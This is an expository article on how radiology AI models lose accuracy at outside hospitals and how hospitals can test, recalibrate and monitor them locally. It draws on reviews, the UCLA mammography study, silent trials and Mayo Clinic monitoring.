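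Choosing a copy also becomes harder as requirements are added. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test often poorly predicted performance on another. If each of ten copies had an even chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, the expected number that passed all five would be 10/32, or about 0.3. The developer would have to train many more copies or change how they are trained.

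### Adding constraints to training

Adding a constraint to the training procedure makes it favour models that meet a requirement. If the pipeline is underspecified, the constraint need not reduce accuracy on internal test data, but if the failure is structural, it usually will.

To constrain the kidney model, D'Amour and colleagues trained an LSTM without the time of day as an input. Its internal score was 36.8, slightly higher than that of any of the 15 original models. But a small added network could still predict the time of day from what the model had learned, with 85% accuracy, presumably because the pattern of blood tests reveals it. Deleting a feature therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the information.

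*Cracks in Embeddings* describes a constraint for chest X-rays. The researchers trained the final networks on each image together with an altered version and minimised

½ × loss on original + ½ × loss on altered + (1 − similarity),

where similarity compares the model's internal representations of the two images and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. On altered images, this raised the AUC by up to 0.10 compared with ordinary training. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so the gain may be smaller for others. Another method, which forced the network to describe each image using a fixed set of 128 patterns, had no altered images in its training and made the results worse. A constraint has to target the behaviour the developer wants, and only a stress test can confirm that it worked.

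### When a hospital buys one fixed model

A hospital usually receives a single trained model and can't retrain it. The hospital can still stress test that model, and the results are more relevant to deciding whether to use it than results from other models trained with the same pipeline. But these tests don't show whether one of those other models would do better.

A hospital can ask the developer how many copies of the model it trained, what differed between them, how each did on the internal and stress tests, and whether the chosen copy passed again on fresh cases. A published stress test of the same network design is a poor substitute because, as D'Amour and colleagues emphasize, such results describe individual trained models, not the design.

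A hospital comparing the accuracy of two finished products on its own cases can use the ordinary standard error, without the seed correction, because both models are fixed. The correction matters again when a supplier replaces a model with a retrained version. The new version may have the same design and internal AUC but behave differently on the hospital's scanner, so the hospital needs to repeat its stress tests.

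An update also gives the hospital a rare chance to compare two related models by running the old and new versions on the same recent X-rays and counting how often their decisions differ, which requires no labels. If the decisions differ much more often on images from one scanner than on the rest, radiologists should check those images first. The differences would show where the choice of version affects patients most, but they would not prove underspecification, since the supplier may also have changed the training data.

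## Results from radiology at outside hospitals and in clinical use

Most evidence on how radiology models perform at new hospitals comes from retrospective external tests, which use stored images. Studies of clinical use are rarer. In those studies, radiologists use the software on new patients' scans, so the results also depend on what the radiologists do with its output.

### Research models up to 2021

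*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms from 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. Almost half of the algorithms read chest images. The table shows how performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed. Its counts are calculated from percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

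| Change on outside images | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 |

In all, 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%) did at least slightly worse on outside images. Chance played some part, because the outside datasets were usually smaller than the development datasets. For example, an AUC of 0.90 measured on 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.03, so a model that had lost nothing would appear to lose 0.05 or more about 6% of the time. But it would appear to gain that much about as often, and in the review losses of this size outnumbered gains 42 to 4, so chance can't explain the imbalance.

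Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss in performance. The 86 algorithms covered different organs, diseases and types of scan, and may have been too varied to reveal a pattern. Hospitals still have no rule of thumb for predicting which models will perform well at a new site.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, reports similar findings. In the 77 studies with comparable internal and external results, performance fell by an average of 6% from internal to external testing, and individual changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

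In his summary of the review by Yu and colleagues, Gao gives a misleadingly low figure for how many papers used external data: 83 of 6,018, or 1.4%. The 83 are the studies that met all the inclusion criteria, which excluded externally tested models that used clinical data alongside the images or relied on methods other than deep learning. The 6,018 is probably the number of papers the search returned before screening. In the review of papers from 2015 to 2019, the 77 studies with comparable results make up 14% of the total, so external testing was uncommon in those years, but not as rare as 1.4%.

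### Six later studies of CT and MRI

The models in the 2022 review are now old. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers studies from January 2022 to June 2025, but only six met its requirements, which included reporting both internal and external results for CT or MRI. The table shows five of the six, with the internal figure first in each cell.

| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
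|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | 0.91 → 0.90 | 88% → 83% | 87% → 91% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, MRI | 0.95 → 0.93 | not given | not given |
| Recurrent nasopharyngeal cancer, MRI | 0.92 → 0.88 | 80% → 74% | 91% → 93% |
| Neck fractures, CT | not given | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

The sixth study, on cancer that has spread to the bones, reports that accuracy slipped from 92.3% to 91.1%.

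The review's statement that most external AUCs reached 0.90 is based on four values, three of which were at least 0.90. The median loss was about 0.03, smaller than many of the losses in the older studies. Six studies are too few to tell whether models have improved or whether these happened to be good ones.

The reviewers' table gives little support for their further conclusion that specificity and calibration worsened more than sensitivity. Specificity fell sharply in one study, barely changed in another and rose in two, while sensitivity fell in three of the four. The conclusion about specificity comes almost entirely from the neck-fracture model, and the table contains no calibration results.

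When other researchers tested a model that had won a 2022 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America on older trauma patients, its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If a hospital scanned 1,000 such patients and 20 had a fracture, the model would raise about 294 false alarms instead of 59, while finding the same 17 fractures. A lower threshold can't explain the change, because it would also have raised sensitivity. The reviewers suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may be the cause. They also rate the study at high risk of bias because it compared 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, instead of taking patients as they arrived. Because only 50 patients had no fracture, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 56% to 81%, so the exact figure is uncertain but the fall is probably real.

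The review also concludes that models trained at several centres lost less performance. The prostate model is one of its two examples, yet that model's AUC fell by 0.04, as much as any in the table. Comparing models for different diseases also isn't a good way to judge the effect of multi-centre training, because some diseases are harder to recognise in unfamiliar scans than others.

The multiple sclerosis study is more informative because it compared two versions of a model on the same outside scans. The version trained without generated images reached an AUC of 0.836, while the version trained with them reached 0.933. Hard cases alone can't explain the first version's low score, since the second version did well on the same cases.

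### What pooled averages hide

Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The models in these studies use measurements from MRI scans to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that has spread there. Surgeons and oncologists treat the two differently.

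Pooled sensitivity was 88.9% in internal tests and 83.8% in external tests, while pooled specificity was 83.0% and 80.7%. Yesil attributes the lower external results to differences between scanners and imaging protocols, but averages like these can't identify a cause. The article also warns that models miss nearly three in ten metastases. That figure comes from a harder task, in which the models also had to consider lymphoma, not from testing at a new hospital.

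*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis of studies up to 2026, covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has removed all of an oesophageal tumour. Pooled sensitivity was 77% in internal tests (95% interval 72% to 81%) and 73% in external ones (61% to 81%). The intervals overlap, so the average loss could be anywhere from zero to large. The internal average came from 27 sets of patients and the external one from 16, so the difference between them does not show how much sensitivity any particular model lost.

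The spread of results matters more to a hospital than the average. The researchers calculated a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a further study would fall. For internal sensitivity, it runs from 57% to 89%, far wider than the interval for the average. A hospital that expected 77% sensitivity from a new model of this kind could easily be wrong by 15 points, even before the model was used at another hospital.

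The same meta-analysis found that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs fell. Newer models could be overfitting to the hospitals where they were trained, or researchers could have begun choosing harder external tests. The 16 datasets over seven years are too few to tell which.

### A mammography ensemble in three populations

A model can also do well at one outside hospital and worse at the next. At UCLA, Hsu and colleagues tested a mammography ensemble that came out of a public competition and combines the scores of 11 models. Its AUC was 0.90 among patients of Kaiser Permanente Washington, the health system that supplied its training data, and 0.92 in its first external test, at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. After that test, a developer could reasonably have expected the ensemble to work elsewhere.

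At UCLA, the ensemble of 11 models had an AUC of 0.85 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.87). The test used 37,317 examinations of 26,817 women, weighted to represent all 121,753 examinations in the programme. Individually, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83, so combining them helped but did not bring the AUC back to its earlier level. The table compares the ensemble with the radiologists who originally read the mammograms.

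| | Radiologists | Ensemble | Ensemble plus radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the radiologists' specificity | 82.6% | 54.7% | 81.3% |
| Specificity at the radiologists' sensitivity | 93.0% | 69.7% | 92.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists. Hsu and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, and a woman was much more likely to have a biopsy if her radiologist had recalled her. If the ensemble flagged a small cancer that the radiologist had missed, and doctors found it two years later, the study counted the flag as a false alarm. This bias is unlikely to account for a 28-point gap in sensitivity.

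A change of manufacturer did not cause the lower AUC, because all the UCLA machines were made by Hologic and the other two populations had similar equipment. A difference in how common cancer was would not lower the AUC by itself. But the UCLA patients did differ from the other two populations, which were predominantly White. About 59% of the UCLA examinations were of White women, and 6% were of women who had already had breast cancer.

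Scars from earlier breast surgery explain only part of the gap between the ensemble and the radiologists. At the radiologists' sensitivity, the ensemble flagged about 30% of healthy women and the radiologists flagged 7%, a difference of about 23 percentage points. Women with a history of breast cancer would account for only about 6 of those points even if the ensemble had flagged all of them.

The last column of the table is the closest to how a hospital would use such software, because it combines the ensemble's score with the radiologist's judgement. The combination had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 in all three populations, but the radiologist's contribution to this overall figure hid the model's weakness. The combination was no better than the radiologists alone at UCLA, and in women with a history of breast cancer it was clearly worse, with a sensitivity of 60% against the radiologists' 85%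 and a specificity of 80% against their 95%. Its specificity was also lower than the radiologists' among Hispanic women, at 89% against 93%.

Neither the ensemble nor its 11 models was a product in use. Hsu and colleagues advise hospitals to check how any model performs locally before adopting it. Products on the market can also differ in performance. Hsu and colleagues mention a 2020 study that compared three commercial mammography products on European women, in which one product did significantly better than the other two and outperformed the human readers.

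### Evidence about commercial products

Companies usually have to show a regulator some evidence before selling a diagnostic product, but hospitals may see little of it. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or individual hospital.

Three of the 20 products had separate results for each scanner manufacturer. One of these three detects lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer. Its sensitivity ranged from 65% on General Electric scanners to 69% on Canon scanners. False alarms, which a radiologist has to check and dismiss, varied more, from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient. The patients scanned on each make may also have differed, so the scanners may not fully explain these differences.

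Many studies of commercial products have been published, but most products have few. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products from 142 companies. According to the Dutch magazine ICT&health, the team found only one study for 135 of the products and at least ten for each of nine others, including 34 for the most studied, the chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR. A single good study covers one or a few hospitals, and most of these products have no second study to show whether the result holds elsewhere.

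The review's main aim was to find out how often researchers report whether a product works equally well for different groups of patients. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave the number of patients in at least one group defined by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 83 gave the product's performance by group, and 77 of those (14% of all 545), covering 52 products, also gave the size of the groups. Walston and colleagues found no clear increase in this kind of reporting over time.

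A good overall figure can hide a poor one for a group. In their supplement, Walston and colleagues calculate how bad the hidden figure could be:

lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to that group. Take 100 patients with a disease, 53 of them men, and a product that finds 84. If all 16 missed patients are men, the product has found 37 of 53, or 70%, although its overall sensitivity is 84%.

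Overall sensitivity guarantees less about smaller groups. Asian patients made up 14% of the typical study that recorded race or ethnicity, so a product with an overall sensitivity of 90% could be finding as few as 29% of the Asian patients with the disease. Black patients made up just under 10%, so a product with the same overall sensitivity could be missing every Black patient with the disease. These are worst cases, not estimates, and nobody expects a product to fail in exactly one group. The calculation should also strictly use the group's share of the patients with the disease, which can differ from its share of everyone scanned. It still shows why a hospital can't infer a group's results from the average.

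Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They use the standard formula for comparing two proportions, though they call it a Wilson interval. By this formula, a study needs about 140 patients with tuberculosis of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% sensitivity in one sex and 85% in the other. If 10% of those X-rayed have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 people in all. One published study that they checked had 1,232 people, of whom 132 had tuberculosis, fewer than the number needed for one sex alone. According to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, a release from the researchers' university, 67% of the tuberculosis datasets were at risk of being too small to compare the sexes.

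The 77 studies with group results vary greatly in size, with 8 patients in one and 55,581 in another. The product's maker sponsored at least ten of them, and more than 30 had authors with a conflict of interest. Hospitals therefore have less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

### Products used on current patients

Almost all the evidence so far comes from stored images. In the opinion article *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) distinguishes three kinds of validity. Technical validity is accuracy on a dataset. Workflow validity is whether the product fits into radiologists' work, for example by moving urgent scans up the queue without sending radiologists too many alerts. Clinical validity is whether patients receive different treatment or do better. Navarro-Ballester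 argues that most studies test only technical validity.

*Artificial intelligence for diagnostics in radiology practice* reviews 140 studies from January 2020 to January 2025. Only seven evaluated how hospitals had put a product into use, while 74 examined what people thought about AI. Another 53 measured effectiveness, but a product can be effective in a research setting that is very different from a busy department. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reviews 13 studies of software for three-dimensional mammograms. Twelve used stored examinations, and one followed new patients.

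Breast screening is the main exception. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with software. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the software group, the software first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists found more cancers in the software group, with far less reading and without a marked rise in false alarms. In PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, radiologists who used software also found more cancers without recalling more women. PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with and without it are harder to compare.

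These results are compatible with the losses in retrospective tests, because the studies measured something else. In both, a radiologist made the final decision about each woman, as in the last column of the UCLA table. Both also took place in organised screening programmes, where women of similar ages have the same standard views taken under common quality rules, so patients, equipment and working practice vary less than they do between ordinary hospitals. Conditions are less uniform in an emergency department that buys software to find brain haemorrhages. Its patients arrive with head injuries, strokes or recent surgery, and staff may need to act on an alert within minutes. Although success in breast screening is good evidence that a product can work at many sites, it is only weak evidence that a different product will work there.

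### Which results reach print

Published results can make models look better than they are, because a developer who sees a large performance loss at an outside hospital may improve the model instead of reporting the failure. Suppose 40 of every 100 external tests show a loss of 0.10 or more, and researchers publish only half of those but all the rest. Then 20 of the 80 published tests, or 25%, will show such a loss, close to the 24% that Yu and colleagues found. There is no way to know whether this happened, but the 24% figure is consistent with it.

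European rules require companies to monitor how their products perform after sale but don't require them to publish what they find, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. Those unpublished records probably contain more information about everyday performance than the journals do.

The bias can also make products look worse than they are. A study in which a famous product fails attracts attention, while a hospital where the product works as expected has little reason to write a paper. Walston and colleagues suspect that research on products already in wide use is seen as less novel, which would keep both ordinary successes and minor failures out of journals. Competition results are distorted too, because the best score among many entrants is partly luck. A winner will usually do somewhat worse on its next test, even if the hospital is no different.

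Results on outside data depend on the choice of cases as well as the choice of papers. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that one study in the 2022 review used a public collection of breast ultrasound images for its outside test, and that the collection contained very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on outside images than on internal ones, since the outside images may be unrepresentative or may overlap with the training data.

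Other researchers have made their tests harder than clinical practice. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compares a commercial product with 26 radiologists on 300 X-rays arranged as ten mock examinations. The radiologists had all recently passed the real examination, but on average they passed only four of the ten mock ones. A low score for the software on such cases would be weak evidence about its accuracy on routine X-rays. Comparing it with the radiologists is fairer than judging its score alone, because they read the same images.

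These biases can't be added up to correct the published averages, but a hospital can check which ones apply to a particular study by asking who paid for it, whether it included every patient over a period or a selected group, and whether the share of patients with the disease was realistic. The neck-fracture test fails the last two checks because half its patients had fractures. The UCLA test does well on both, although it left out examinations with missing images or clinical data.

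### Can these results reveal underspecification?

Researchers often mention underspecification when a model does worse at an outside hospital. The 2025 review of CT and MRI studies lists it as a key obstacle, but its evidence is that all six models did better in internal tests than in external ones. As with the mammography ensemble, that result has several other possible explanations.

The multiple sclerosis study rules out one explanation, that the outside scans were simply too hard to read. But the two versions of the model had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether the problem was underspecification or a structural failure that the added images corrected.

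The reviews give one internal and one external result for each algorithm, so readers can't use them to check for underspecification by comparing retrained copies of the same algorithm.

Even the 34 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product, don't fill the gap. They may cover several versions of the software as well as many hospitals, so a difference in results between two studies could come from the version or the hospital. A company could run the comparison itself by keeping the copies it trained but did not release, and testing them on the same outside images it uses to validate the product.

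## Testing and monitoring at the hospital that uses the model

Published studies can help a hospital choose which products to consider, but they can't show how a product will perform on that hospital's scanners and patients. The hospital can find this out in stages, each of which can catch failures that the others miss.

| Stage | What happens | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | The model reads stored local scans with known answers | Lost accuracy, weakness in particular groups |
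| Silent run | The model reads new scans, but staff don't see the output | Missing or altered images, recent changes in patients, slow processing |
| Choice of threshold | The hospital decides which scores trigger a flag | Too many false alarms or missed cases |
| Limited release | A few radiologists use the output | Ignored alerts, too much trust in the model |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks the model for as long as it is in use | New scanners, renamed scans, gradual changes in patients |

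### A test on past cases

*The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues) describes a test of this kind at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario that was considering a product that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. On 250 recent local X-rays, sensitivity was 75.2% (95% interval 66.8% to 82.4%) and specificity was 82.9% (75.1% to 89.1%).

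Part of the gap may come from different definitions of "abnormal". The product looks for ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs and the space around them, while radiologists also report others, such as bone disease. But the hospital wanted to sort all its X-rays, so a patient whose abnormality the product wasn't built to detect would still go to the back of the queue.

The team also tested the product on 160 images chosen to be difficult or important. Sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5% for critical findings, unusual findings and X-rays with a single abnormality. Two of these groups had just 20 images each, so the true figure for either could be from about 30% to 70%. A radiologist then reviewed the errors one by one and found a failure that an average over 250 X-rays would not have revealed. The product had missed an obvious case of pneumomediastinum, air in the central part of the chest, which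 can be a surgical emergency. Three models that the team trained on public data had missed it too.

The chosen images included 20 pneumothorax patients with a chest tube and 20 without. Dunnmon's *Separating Hope from Hype* cites an experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that shows why this split is useful. A common type of chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but 0.95 on images with a tube and 0.77 on images without one.

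The hospital also has to decide which diagnoses to treat as correct when it tests the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. If a hospital treats one radiologist's report as the truth, some of the model's apparent errors will be the radiologist's, so a second reader should check the cases where the model and the report disagree.

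### How many cases the test needs

The usual formula for estimating sensitivity (Se) to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

number of diseased cases = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d².

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 diseased cases. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 13,900 consecutive scans to find them. A margin of 10 points requires only 35 diseased cases, or 3,500 scans. There are usually enough healthy cases, since 13,900 scans would give specificity to within about half a point.

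Proving that a model meets a minimum sensitivity takes more cases than estimating its sensitivity. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% and the hospital requires at least 85%. With 139 diseased cases, the measured sensitivity will be below 90% about half the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval will then usually be below 85%. Sanayei and colleagues use a stricter calculation, which requires 304 diseased cases for an 80% chance of passing such a test. If the hospital expects 95% and accepts 85%, 68 are enough.

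Trillium could manage with few images because about half its chest X-rays show some abnormality. Even so, Sanayei and colleagues estimate that during routine work it would have taken six months to collect the first 80% of their 410 images and up to three years to collect the rarest.

### What enriched samples distort

To avoid reading 13,900 scans, a hospital can search its archive for 139 diseased cases and add 139 healthy ones. This enriched sample has a larger share of diseased patients than the hospital normally sees. If both groups are representative, the sample still gives valid estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but it distorts positive predictive value and calibration. For a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of flags are correct in the enriched sample, compared with 8% at a prevalence of 1%. The hospital can adjust positive predictive value and calibration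 if it knows its real prevalence.

Errors in how the hospital chooses the cases are harder to correct. If it finds diseased patients by searching radiologists' reports, the sample leaves out the patients whose disease the radiologists missed, who are the ones a second reader would help most. Adding difficult cases lowers the overall result. Suppose a model detects 90% of common cases and 50% of rare ones, and 5% of diseased patients have the rare kind. Its sensitivity is 88% in practice, but 70% in a sample where half the diseased cases are rare. The hospital should therefore report results for common and rare cases separately.

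The choice of healthy cases also affects the test result. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with other patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. A hospital that took its fracture cases from the emergency department and its healthy cases from an outpatient clinic would partly be measuring how well the model distinguishes the two departments.

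### The silent run

Stored images can differ from the ones a model receives in daily use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model the team built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads kidney ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data. When the team ran it on new patients for five months without showing clinicians the output, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

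The new patients were younger, and the obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side, so the researchers first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, and the new ones were PNGs, which don't. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.84 without retraining. A test on past cases would have missed this fault if all the stored images had been JPEGs.

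The team retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.92, depending on whether the model also received age and side. The patients were different, so retraining may not explain all of the further improvement.

Kwong and colleagues also report that sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup with obstructed kidneys. For girls it was 100%, with a 95% interval of 100% to 100%. But the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, so the result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 60%. A silent run of a few months is usually too short to determine how well a model works for small groups.

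A silent run also can't show how clinicians would respond to the model's output, since they never see it. Hospitals have little guidance on how long a silent run should last or what to measure. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found large differences in how researchers conduct such trials and no clear guidelines for them.

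### Resetting the threshold, recalibrating or retraining

If the tests reveal a problem, the hospital or the supplier can make three kinds of change.

| Change | Local data needed | What it can fix | New errors it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Labelled diseased and healthy cases, including about 139 diseased ones for a 5-point margin | Too many false alarms or misses, if the ranking is still good | A threshold that fits chance features of a small sample, or suits only one of several scanners |
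| Recalibrate | Labelled cases at the hospital's real prevalence, or weighted to match it | Predicted risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Wrong risks if the sample is enriched; an old threshold that now flags different patients |
| Retrain | Usually hundreds or thousands of labelled images, plus separate test cases | Poor ranking | Overfitting, local shortcuts, changed results for individual patients |

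Resetting the threshold is the simplest change, but a small sample makes it unreliable. If a hospital picks the threshold that catches 45 of 50 diseased patients, the sensitivity on future patients could be from about 79% to 96%. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold aiming for 90% sensitivity, but sensitivity in the second silent trial was 97% to 99%. Specificity was only 52% to 54%, so a higher threshold might have avoided many false alarms while still meeting the target.

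Recalibration replaces each predicted risk using the formula

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of disease. The hospital estimates a and b from its own cases. The number a raises or lowers all the risks, and b spreads them out or draws them together. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. If only the prevalence differs, the correction described earlier supplies a, and b is 1. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of the two groups. Estimating a and b is unlikely to need fewer.

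Retraining can improve the ranking itself, but the hospital usually needs the supplier's help and has to test the new model again. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that simpler intensive-care models trained only on local data often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere. Those models used patient records, though, and image models generally need far more data.

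The hospital should look for the cause before choosing any of these changes. In the kidney trial, no threshold could have made a model with an AUC of 0.50 useful. Retraining on the new files might have worked, but the problem could have returned the next time somebody changed the format. Converting the files took less work and needed no labelled cases.

### Release to a few users

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, releases its own radiology software in steps. According to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, staff first check that the right scans reach the model and that it runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then use it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the team releases it more widely, usually starting with one site.

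Local testing and monitoring can reveal whether radiologists rely on the model too much. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who read mammograms with error-prone software missed more suspicious findings than those who read without it. In other studies, telling users in advance how a system fails has reduced this effect. A hospital can also limit where it uses a model. For example, if the model detects chest tubes instead of pneumothorax, the hospital could turn it off for inpatients and in intensive care, where tubes are common.

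### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

A biopsy or follow-up scan may not confirm a diagnosis for months. In the meantime, a hospital can track the images going into the model, how often the model flags patients, and how often radiologists disagree with it.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a week, 1% of the patients have the disease, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The model should flag about 9 diseased and 99 healthy patients a week, or 108 in all, though the total will usually vary by chance between about 80 and 140.

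| | Flags per week | Diseased patients missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 108 | 1 |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 158 | 1 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 105 | 4 |

The alert rate would reveal the loss of specificity within a week or so, but it would barely change with the loss of sensitivity, which is more dangerous. Comparing the model's output with radiologists' diagnoses can reveal that loss. If radiologists find the disease in patients the model has not flagged, the number of such cases in a four-week period would rise from about 4 to about 16. This works only if the radiologists form their opinion before they see the model's output, because otherwise they may miss the same patients. The alert rate can also change because the patients have changed, as when Epic's sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic.

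Changes in the images can be the earliest warning. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own imaging tools, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Its monitoring software compares scan settings and patient characteristics with those in the development data and alerts staff when a new scanner model appears. Cook and colleagues describe two cases in which a tool's weekly runs fell to zero. In one, somebody had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the tool. In the other, a change to the computer system had cut off a tool that outlines the prostate, and the team retired it because an alternative was already in use for other purposes.

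Another Mayo tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail often after the hospital introduced a new type of CT scanner. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but when the team examined the failures together, it found that the new scanners' large images and thin slices had caused them. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case without the tool's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it. The team stopped sending such scans to the tool and began developing a new model.

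These were technical faults, which are fairly easy to notice because the software produces no output. A model that keeps running but becomes less accurate is harder to catch. The clearest example in Van Calster and colleagues' paper is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. It was tested against 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing error.

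*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual, with staff reacting to complaints or incident reports. Regularly auditing randomly chosen scans is more reliable. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (2024), Pettet, West and colleagues used this method to check a brain-haemorrhage detector on scans from 44 UK hospitals. Several of these researchers worked for the company that makes the detector.

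Random audits matter most if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because the hospital then has no human reading to compare with the software's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. If they re-read 300 and find no missed disease, up to about 1% of the X-rays the software called normal could still show disease.

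### Is general validity a sensible aim?

Some researchers doubt that developers should try to build models that work everywhere. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue that people who focus on broad generalisability can overlook models that would be useful in a particular place. They would rather judge a model by whether it helps in patient care.

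Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want every hospital to test a model before using it and to repeat the test regularly, retraining the model where needed. They point out that many models use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order. Because care differs so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in all three.

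This argument is strongest for models based on patient records. A broken bone looks much the same in Mumbai as in Durham, so an image model can reasonably aim to work in both, even if the scanners and patients differ. But calibration often fails to transfer even when ranking holds up fairly well. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In a new group, the AUC would be expected to lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number predicted. A new hospital could not use the average from other hospitals to work out where in these ranges its own results would be.

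Many hospitals can't do local tests, which is the main objection to relying on them. A hospital that takes 5,000 relevant scans a year at 1% prevalence sees 50 patients with the disease, so it would need almost three years to collect 139. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. Sanayei and colleagues say that most hospitals also lack the staff to assemble a large local dataset, and must rely on outside results, skip the test or give up on the product. Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly under-representing regions with little data may worsen global health inequity.

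A hospital can estimate a model's sensitivity more precisely by combining a small local test with results from other hospitals. Suppose the model's sensitivity averages 88% across many hospitals, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 5 points. A small hospital tests the model on 35 diseased patients, and it detects 28, or 80%. That result alone has a standard error of about 6.8 points. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 85%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The combined estimate is a better guide than either source alone, but only if the hospital resembles the others. If its scanner is of a type that nobody has tested, the average from other hospitals is of little use.

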